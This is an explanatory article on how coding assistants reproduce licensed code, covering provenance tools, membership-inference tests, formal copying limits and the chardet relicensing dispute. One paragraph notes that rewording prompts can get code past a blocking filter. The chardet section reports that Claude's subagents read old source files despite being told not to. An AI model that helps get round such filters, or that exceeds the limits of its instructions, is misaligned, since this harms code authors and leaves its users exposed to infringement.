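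The filter also can't show who owns a passage. A match may lead to a fork, or to a project that has put the wrong licence on someone else's file. No match means only that the filter found nothing similar in its index, and models also learn from code outside that index. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, publishes its answers under a copyleft licence, but a snippet from there is in GitHub's index only if someone has pasted it into a public repository. Meeus and colleagues note that suppliers increasingly train on users' coding sessions, which may contain private code that no public index covers. According to *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025), general chatbots such as ChatGPT offer users no such filter.

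Jeremy Soller, an engineer at the computer maker System76, warned in the DevClass report that someone could keep prompting Copilot until it reproduced the code they wanted, and then blame Copilot. If a developer reworded a blocked request for a distinctive function several times until a version got through, the assistant's logs could show it, and a court would be much less likely to accept that the developer had no reason to suspect copying. Rewording a blocked request for a `pom.xml` is harmless, though.

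## Tools that trace generated code to its source

When generated code matches existing code, an assistant can show it to the developer with a link to where it appears, instead of blocking it. A developer who knows that a function comes from a particular library can follow the library's licence or replace the function. Provenance tools trace generated code to its likely source and licence. Some look the code up in an index, and some search the web after the model has written it. Others start from an existing file and test whether the model trained on it.

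### Looking the code up in an index

Copilot's version is called code referencing. It runs when the matching-code setting is Allow, and in the products that can't block matches. When a developer accepts a suggestion, Copilot searches the filter's index for it. GitHub limited the search to 10 to 20 milliseconds. If Copilot finds a match, it adds an entry to a log in the code editor. The entry gives the suggestion's position, links to the matching files and any licences GitHub found for them. Copilot Chat puts a similar notice under its answer.

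Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the developer has altered, or code the developer wrote. Its references rely on the same index and match length as its filter, so a copy with renamed identifiers that gets past the filter probably gets no reference either.

Amazon Q Developer, an assistant from Amazon's cloud division AWS, keeps a similar log. According to AWS's documentation, the log records where the developer accepted the suggestion, the licence, the source and the matching fragment. Amazon closed the product to new users in May 2026 and is replacing it with Kiro, according to Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*. Kiro's *Code references* describes the same kind of log.

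An index of public code can show that a passage exists elsewhere, but not that the model trained on it. That requires the training data itself, which few companies publish. StarCoder's developers released a search tool for theirs. The most ambitious example is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which covers the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the institute's largest OLMo 2 model. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain, it works in five steps:

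1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. A 200-token answer keeps ten.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches and combines excerpts from the same document.
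5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the question and answer.

The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary, and halving the list about 42 times is enough to search 4.6 trillion entries. A typical answer takes 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace's matches can't continue past a line break, a rule that suits prose better than code. The tool would have to match the 20-line retry function from the GPL library line by line, and often in smaller pieces, because dots also end a match and code contains many of them. It should still work well on the joke about knocking, which is one unusual sentence on one line.

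Renaming causes more trouble. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker. They cut fragments from known files, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and used each tool to search for the originals among 100,000 files. HybridSourceTracker converts a fragment into a list of numbers, finds the 100 files whose lists are closest, and ranks those by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment. A tool scores 100 if it always ranks the right file first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

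| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens (one or two lines) | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens (about four lines) | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens (six or seven lines) | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens (about 11 lines) | 53.4 | 95.4 |

The comparison seems to favour HybridSourceTracker slightly, because only about half of its fragments had gone through the renaming step. But its average score fell by just four points when the researchers made renaming six times as likely, so most of the gap is probably real. The fragments came from real files rather than from a model, and searching billions of files would be harder.

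### Searching the web afterwards

A tool that searches the web doesn't need the training data, so it can work with any model. Some chatbots already add links to their answers. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those links lead to code similar to the code in the answer. The researchers gave Bing Copilot and Google's Gemini 278 programming requests in six languages, all for tasks that had known solutions online. After discarding trivial code, they had 243 snippets from Bing Copilot and 194 from Gemini. Two people checked each of the 1,520 links.

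| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with non-trivial code | 175 | 173 |
| Links | 1,006 | 514 |
| Links to matching code | 213 (21%) | 14 (3%) |
| Requests with at least one such link | 115 (66%) | 11 (6%) |

These totals are the sums of the results for each language. The study's abstract gives the shares of relevant links as 66% and 28%, which don't match its tables.

Many of the links had little to do with the code. Bing Copilot returned at least 49 links to the photo agency Getty Images. For a Java program that extracts data from a web page, its only relevant link led to JavaScript. When the researchers asked Gemini for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself. For 30 requests, they also asked each chatbot which link had the most similar code. None of Bing Copilot's choices was relevant, and only four of Gemini's were. The tests date from about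 2024, so newer assistants may do better.

CodeGenLink, an extension for Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor, checks the links before showing them. Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025), in *CodeGenLink*, describe the process:

1. The developer asks for code through the extension or selects code already in the editor.
2. The extension has a language model search the web for pages about that code.
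3. It extracts the code from each page and compares it with the generated code. One measure is the share of the generated lines that a clone detector finds on the page, and another is the similarity of the words used.
4. It drops pages that score below a threshold set by the developer.
5. It looks for a licence in the repository's records, then in its licence file. For other sites, it uses the site's general terms or searches the page for the name of a licence.

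The researchers tried it on 201 Java and Python tasks. Their earlier study had already found a relevant link for 101 of these, so the conditions were favourable, but the searches found highly relevant code for only 26 of them. The searches found highly relevant code for 11 of the other 100 tasks, which came from real projects.

The filter did better at removing bad links. When the clone detector had to match at least half of the generated lines, 88% of the links the filter kept were relevant in the first group and 90% in the second. At a threshold of 80%, all of them were relevant. The number of true sources the tool missed is unknown, because nobody has a list of generated snippets with their known origins. An empty result from CodeGenLink is therefore weak evidence that the code is original.

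It found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 17 of those licences were wrong. Many of the wrong ones covered the text of the web page but not the code on it.

### Testing whether the model trained on a file

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on his library usually can't search the training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a file was in that data by testing whether the model responds to it as it would to a file it was trained on.

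*Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) presents TraWiC, a tool that predicts whether a file was in a code model's training data. It collects the names of variables, functions and classes in the file, along with strings and comments. It hides one of these at a time and prompts the model to fill the gap from the code before and after it. Names must match the original exactly, while strings and comments only have to be similar. A classifier then uses the matches to make the prediction.

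TraWiC would hide every occurrence of `grudges` in the retry function. Most programmers would call a count of failures something like `errors`, so a model that fills in `grudges` has probably seen the library or a copy of it. Filling in `url` would be almost no evidence of this. Majdinasab and colleagues cite research that found a 6.9% chance that two developers would choose the same name for a variable. If the choices were independent, three names would match by coincidence about once in 3,000 cases, but names in the same function are seldom independent.

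In tests on more than 10,700 files from 314 projects, using three models whose training data could be checked, TraWiC was right 83.87% of the time, compared with 47.64% for NiCad, a clone detector, and 55% for JPlag.

Other methods use the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which the companies behind commercial assistants seldom reveal in full. The simplest, the loss attack, assumes that a model finds a file less surprising if it has trained on it. A more elaborate one, PAC, compares the file with altered versions of itself:

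s(x) = L(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(x̃ᵢ)

Here L is the gap between the tokens the model predicts with the most and least confidence, and the x̃ᵢ are n copies of the file, usually five, in which PAC has randomly swapped tokens. The difference between a file and its altered copies should be larger if the model was trained on that file. But random swaps usually produce code that won't run, and a model assigns low probability to broken code whether or not it was trained on the original.

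*AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) adapts PAC to code. It works out the grammatical structure of the file, then swaps only parts of the same kind. In the retry function, it could exchange the numbers 0.35 and 1.7, and the result would still be valid Python.

Koohestani and colleagues tested the methods on Java files with four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but did not report how many files they used. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training file above a random unseen one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

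| Model | Loss attack | PAC | PAC on near-copies of training files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum 4B | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.679 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.622 | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| SmolLM3 3B, a general model | 0.572 | 0.579 | 0.578 |

AST-PAC's results appear only in charts. It did better as files became larger and more complex, while PAC got worse. It did worse on files with many names and comments, and it changed small files too little for a useful comparison.

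These scores would not be much help in court. If the scores of training files and unseen files both followed bell curves of the same width, a test with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen files would catch only about 16% of the training files. The test also flags near-copies, which Koohestani and colleagues see as a strength because small edits don't hide a file. This is a problem for an author, though, because a positive result doesn't show whether the model was trained on the author's file or on somebody else's edited copy.

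Part of the difficulty is building a fair test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training and unseen texts for length and vocabulary, and where possible for quality and date. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68. When the training texts differed in kind from the unseen ones, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a method can appear to detect training when it is detecting another difference. This is a reason for caution about TraWiC's higher accuracy. *RepoMark* (2025) adds that auditors in a real audit have no files with known answers for setting the threshold, so they can't guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

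Even a perfect test of whether a model trained on a file could not show that a given suggestion came from that file. Such a test could help an author prove access, but it would be of little use to a developer looking at 20 unfamiliar lines.

### Why a match does not prove origin

A file that matches generated code isn't necessarily its source. GitHub suggests testing code referencing by typing the first line of FizzBuzz, a standard beginners' exercise. One sample log lists two matching files, one under version 3 of the GPL and one with no identified licence. Another lists one file under the MIT licence and one whose licence is unknown. A developer can write FizzBuzz without a GPL licence, and the log doesn't show who wrote that version first, if there was a single first author.

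The retry function has an author, but the tool may still point to the wrong repository. Its log might list the GPL library, a project that copied the function and relabelled it as MIT, and a student's repository with no licence. Choosing the MIT project would be convenient but wrong. In the chatbot study, 44 of the 115 Bing Copilot answers that linked to matching code included more than one such link.

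Dates can help identify the original, and in 2022 GitHub planned to let developers sort matches by commit date, when someone saved the code to the repository. The log entries it now documents give a link and a licence but no date. A developer can look up the date, but the earliest copy on record isn't necessarily the original. Jahanshahi and colleagues found about 1.8 billion pairs of open-source projects that shared at least one copied file, and treated the project with the earliest known commit as the creator. Under that method, the first person to upload code from a book or a private repository would count as its creator. The original may also have been deleted, leaving only the copies.

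A tool can identify the right repository but report the wrong licence. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study of GitHub projects that found the main declared licence did not cover all the licences inside the project in about half of cases. A developer should therefore read the header of the matching file.

A page linked as a source may itself contain code that came from an AI system. Bifolco and colleagues found 28 pages linked by Bing Copilot that their owners had updated after the model's training ended.

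### Following the licence once the source is known

If the retry function turns out to come from an MIT project, the developer can keep it. He copies the author's copyright line and the full permission text into the source file, or into a notices file that goes out with the product. A comment such as this one helps the next person who edits the code:

```python
# fetch_json: adapted from the politefetch library
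# Copyright (c) 2021 Jane Doe
# MIT licence: full text in THIRD_PARTY_NOTICES.txt
```

The notice also has to go to customers, including those who receive only the compiled program, so a comment in the source code is not enough.

If the function is under version 2 of the GPL, releasing the whole program on GPL terms also means including the licence text, marking changed files with the dates of the changes, and providing the source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it. Most companies with a closed product would rather remove the function or ask the author to sell them a different licence.

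A company that has already shipped the function should find out which version of the GPL applies. Under version 2, the company's rights end as soon as it breaks the terms. Version 3 restores them permanently if this is the first notice of a violation from that copyright holder and the company fixes the problem within 30 days of receiving it. The company could do so by releasing the source or stopping distribution of the function.

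### When a warning ends innocence

A reference to the source can change how much a US court awards, because the court can reduce damages to as little as $200 only if the company had no reason to suspect infringement. A log entry that links 300 accepted lines to a GPL library gives the company a reason. If the company reads the entry and ships the lines anyway, the author can argue that the infringement was wilful, which would raise the maximum award.

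Because the warning links to the source repository, the developer also loses his best argument against the notice rule, that he could not have known which repository to open.

Copilot logs a reference after the developer accepts the suggestion, so the first copy, in the developer's file, may be innocent, while the copies the company makes when it releases the product a week later may not be. The law is less clear if nobody opens the log. The developer can truthfully say he did not know, but the code's author would reply that a company that allows matching code and never reads the references is reckless. No court appears to have decided this question for a coding assistant.

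Ignoring a warning is not always reckless. A reference that connects eight ordinary lines to 40 repositories under five licences gives little reason to suspect infringement, though the developer would be in a stronger position if he wrote down why he kept them. If a developer follows a reference to an MIT project and adds its notice, then learns that the project had copied GPL code, he still infringes. But he could argue, as the music wholesaler Orchard did successfully in *Bryant*, that he reasonably relied on someone else's assurance.

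A developer can still be liable without having received a warning. The lack of a warning can support a plea of innocence, but only weakly if the developer had turned the references off or had edited the suggestion so that Copilot never checked it. Turning the references off to avoid creating logs that an author could demand in a lawsuit would be a poor choice for a company, because it would also lose its best chance of finding the copy before its customers receive it.

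## Clean rooms and mathematical limits on copying

Provenance tools look for a copy after the model has written it. Some researchers have instead tried to prove in advance that a model will rarely write one. Their proofs compare the model with one that never trained on the work in question. This second model is like the programmers in a clean room, whom a software company keeps away from code they must not copy.

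### Comparing a model with one that never trained on the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a standard called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they imagine a "safe" model that trained without access to C. In the strict version of the definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

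p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to C. The smaller k is, the less the model can favour a copy.

If a safe model gives each token of a distinctive 50-token passage a probability of 10%, its chance of writing the whole passage is 10⁻⁵⁰. If k is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to write it, a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷. If the safe model gives each token of a predictable ten-token line a probability of 90%, it writes the line about 35% of the time, so the limit doesn't restrict how often the real model can write it. This fits copyright law, which allows people to write the same thing independently.

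Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, and then scales the results up so that they total 100%. This example, adapted from theirs, puts the 20-line retry function from the GPL library in model A's half and another memorized function in model B's:

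| Output | Model A | Model B | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retry function | 50% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| The other function | About 0 | 50% | About 0 | About 0 |
| An ordinary answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Another ordinary answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each model copies half the time, but the combined model almost never does. The scaling doubles the remaining probabilities, so no output is more than twice as likely as under either model, and k is 1. In general, k is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d is the share of probability on which the two models disagree. Even if they disagreed on 99% of it, the combined model would be at most 100 times as likely to copy as the safe model.

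### When the same code is in both halves

If the retry function is in both halves, models A and B may both write it 50% of the time. The smaller of the two probabilities is then 50%, so the combined model copies as often as they do. Because the two models agree completely, the formula gives a k of 0, the best possible score. The arithmetic is correct, but the score is meaningless because neither model is safe for the retry function.

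Vyas and colleagues' general solution is to split the data into more parts. If a work appears in at most m items, m + 1 parts guarantee that at least one part lacks it. For a function in 200 files, that could mean 201 models, each trained on about 0.5% of the data. A supplier could instead put all the related files in the same part, but would have to find them first. Deduplication tools often miss them, especially when projects share single functions rather than whole files.

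### Combining models that write code

Nobody can compute the two probabilities for every possible program, so a practical system has to combine the models one token at a time. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* with two copies of StarCoder, each trained for 50 passes over a different set of 3,000 Python exercises. The copies memorized their exercises almost perfectly.

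Simple token-by-token averaging failed because the combined model could still favour whichever copy had memorized the passage at each step, and these small biases added up. The researchers' method, CP-Fuse, gives less weight to the copy that assigns a higher probability to the text so far. The table shows exact matches and JPlag similarity for the worst 5% of outputs, and the share of problems solved in a separate test on the APPS programming set.

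| Method | Exact match (characters) | JPlag similarity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | About 1,400 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 42% to 43% |
| MemFree filter | About 160 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 32% |
| Token-by-token averaging | About 280 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 45% |
| CP-Fuse | About 70 | 0.03 | 47% |

A copy of the model that had never trained on the exercises still matched them for about 44 characters, so CP-Fuse came fairly close to the level expected by chance. It solved no fewer problems, while the filter broke programs by changing single tokens. However, CP-Fuse requires training and running two models, and the test used two sets of exercises with no overlap, an ideal case that public code does not resemble.

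*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far the large model can depart from the small one. With Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter partner, generation was about 1.1 times slower. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large and small models. The copying tests used novels, not code. A small code model would be a less reliable partner, because datasets of permissively licensed code contain relabelled GPL files, and even correctly labelled code usually requires a notice.

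### Cohen's objections

Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that a model can meet the near access-free standard and still copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) describes two kinds of failure.

The limit applies to each answer separately, so it can fail to protect a file when a user combines many answers. Imagine a model that answers every prompt with a single 0 or 1. Each prompt asks about one position in a secret file, and the model gives the correct bit 53.6% of the time, while the safe model flips a fair coin. This model has a k of only 0.1, but a user who asks about each position many times and takes the majority answer can recover the entire file.

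The other failure affects the method of combining two models. Suppose model A has memorized the retry function and always returns it when a prompt describes the idea behind it. Model B never trained on the function and gives it a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Model A gives every other output a probability of zero, so the retry function is the only output whose smaller probability is above zero. Scaling then raises that probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 100%. The formula still holds, but k for this prompt is 166, which is too large to prevent copying. The user receives an exact copy without having typed anything that copyright protects.

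Both models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi found signs of a similar weakness in image generators. They raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% by prompting repeatedly and keeping the closest image, although Cohen notes that they changed the protection method they were testing.

### The blameless user

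Cohen starts with the user instead. A user can get any model to print protected code by pasting it in and asking for it back, and he regards that copying as the user's fault. He wants a guarantee for users who would not have copied without the model's help.

To define such users, he imagines retraining the model on the same data without a particular work and everything derived from it, a setting he calls the clean room. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work, the chance that the user produces something substantially similar to it in its clean room is at most β. This limit also applies to works that the original training data never gave access to. The user may know the work from elsewhere and may send any number of prompts, because the definition concerns only the user's final output.

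Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user, when using the real model, has a probability of at most κ of producing something similar to any protected work. A developer can then choose an acceptable risk κ and work carefully enough to keep β low.

Cohen proves that differentially private training can meet this definition. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one item of data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the model and adding random noise. The training data must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any protected work. If the data gives access to N protected works, the guarantee is

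κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

With ε = 5, N = 20,000, β of one in a billion and a negligible δ, the risk is at most 0.3%. With 200,000 works, the limit rises to 3%. If β is one in a million, the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen suggests that a β of about one in a million is enough to limit the risk to 10% with 200,000 works, but his formula requires about three in a billion.

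Repeated code weakens this guarantee too. If the retry function is in two files, removing it changes two items, which squares the factor e^ε, from 148 to about 22,000. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a model from scratch is hopeless.

Nobody, including the user, can check β. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion, but he writes "I don't have a good answer" to the question of why people can avoid undue influence from works they know. His examples are mostly stories and pictures, and β is probably higher for code because programmers have fewer ways to express the same idea.

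### Differential privacy on code models

Catal and colleagues also fine-tuned their six code models with differential privacy, using ε values of 10, 1 and 0.1. Even at 10, the weakest setting, memorization of licence text fell by about 70% and memorization of import statements almost disappeared. Memorization of control flow, such as `if` statements and loops, fell by only about 20%. The models did not do significantly worse on HumanEval, though a moderate loss could easily go undetected in a comparison of six models.

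*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains, which makes programming tools, fine-tuned its Mellum model on internal Kotlin code with differential privacy, at an ε of about 30. A test for whether a file was in the training data scored 0.901 on the ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.606 on the private one, where 0.5 is guessing. Another language model rated completion quality at 0.753 for the ordinary model and 0.730 for the private one, compared with 0.676 before fine-tuning. But the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the privacy noise. JetBrains built the private model for research and has not deployed it.

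Other researchers report a higher cost. *PrivCode++* (2026) found that ordinary differentially private fine-tuning "degrades substantially" at an ε of 4.

None of these results provides Cohen's guarantee. At an ε of 30, e^ε is about 10 trillion, so the formula gives no protection even for a single work and a β of one in a billion. Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training examples. If every example came from a different protected work, Nδ alone would equal 100%, and if several came from the same work, the data would not be golden. The drop in copying was measured in experiments, not proved mathematically. It also applies only to the fine-tuning files, so a function that the model memorized before fine-tuning has no such protection.

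### What a clean room proves

Cohen borrowed the name "clean room" from a long-standing software practice. One team reads the original program and writes a description of what it must do. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. Altai rewrote its scheduler component in much the same way. If the two programs are similar, the company can show that the similarities come from the task and not from copying. A clean room is mainly a way to prove independent creation, and the law does not require one.

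A clean room's proof of independent creation depends on the programmers not knowing the original code. A code model that trained on the original has already processed the code that the second team must not see. Starting a new conversation in an empty folder doesn't remove what the model memorized. An equivalent clean room would need a model that never trained on the program or on copies of it, and few suppliers could show that they have one.

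### The chardet dispute

This problem became a public dispute in March 2026. Mark Pilgrim released chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, in 2006 under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), a weak copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. The project's changelog describes a "ground-up" rewrite by Blanchard "via Claude".

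Pilgrim objects that version 7 is a modification of LGPL code, so its licence cannot change. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), he also argues that version 7 was not a clean-room implementation, because the maintainer knew the old code.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard largely concedes that the rewrite was not a clean-room one. He had worked on the old code for over a decade, and Claude had trained on it. Without access to the source, Claude could describe chardet's design in detail, though it made errors and invented names for some constants. Blanchard told Claude to start from an empty repository and not to look at the old code, but its subagents read a 567-line file from version 6 in full, two days after Claude had finished the new detection engine. Blanchard himself directed Claude to several other files that he had written.

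Blanchard argues in his defence that the result is not a copy. He compared whole versions of the library with JPlag, which found a maximum similarity of 1.30% between versions 6 and 7. The matches were import lines, command-line setup and a list of language codes. The average similarity of 0.04% is less informative, because version 6 contained about 283,000 lines of generated code. The average between versions 5.2 and 6 was also only 3.3%, although the detection code had carried over unchanged. Copydetect, a tool that compares individual files, scored one file at 59%, but that file is a three-line start-up script of a kind common in Python packages. The main detector file scored 10%, which Blanchard attributes to the public interface he had kept, an obvious way of counting null bytes, and facts about encodings. He also compared the designs, since a program can infringe without sharing any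 text. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, and the new one narrows down the possibilities in 12 steps.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression that survived from the earlier versions.

Blanchard has the better argument on the evidence so far. Pilgrim is right that the process doesn't show that version 7 was written independently, but a copyright owner must still point to something protected that the new version copied. If someone found a protected passage from the original in version 7, Blanchard would struggle to claim independent creation, a defence a real clean room would have left him, because both he and Claude knew the original.

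The wider objection is that anyone could now use AI to rewrite a copyleft program and drop its licence. Blanchard, whose rewrite took five days, replies that companies have reimplemented software for decades, as Compaq did with IBM's PC BIOS in 1982, but admits that the lower cost is disruptive. No court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind.

### Why a low probability is not a defence

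Suppose a supplier proved that its assistant copies protected code in at most one suggestion in ten million. If developers accepted a billion suggestions a year, the proof would still allow 100 copies. Each developer who received one would be liable, because liability depends on whether the code came from the protected work, not on how likely the copying was.

Vyas and colleagues hoped a model's closeness to a safe model could help defend against an infringement claim. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a copier cannot escape liability by showing that he would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the defence fails, because the real model did train on the work and so provided access to it.

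The mathematics can even help the author prove copying. If a safe model would write a passage only once in 10⁵⁰ attempts and the passage appears in a developer's project, it was almost certainly copied, not produced by coincidence.

A mathematical limit on copying is more useful for deciding who should pay for infringement. Cohen proposes that the supplier pay whenever the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts could check this by searching the data, whereas current indemnities may require them to reconstruct how the developer prompted the assistant and edited its output.
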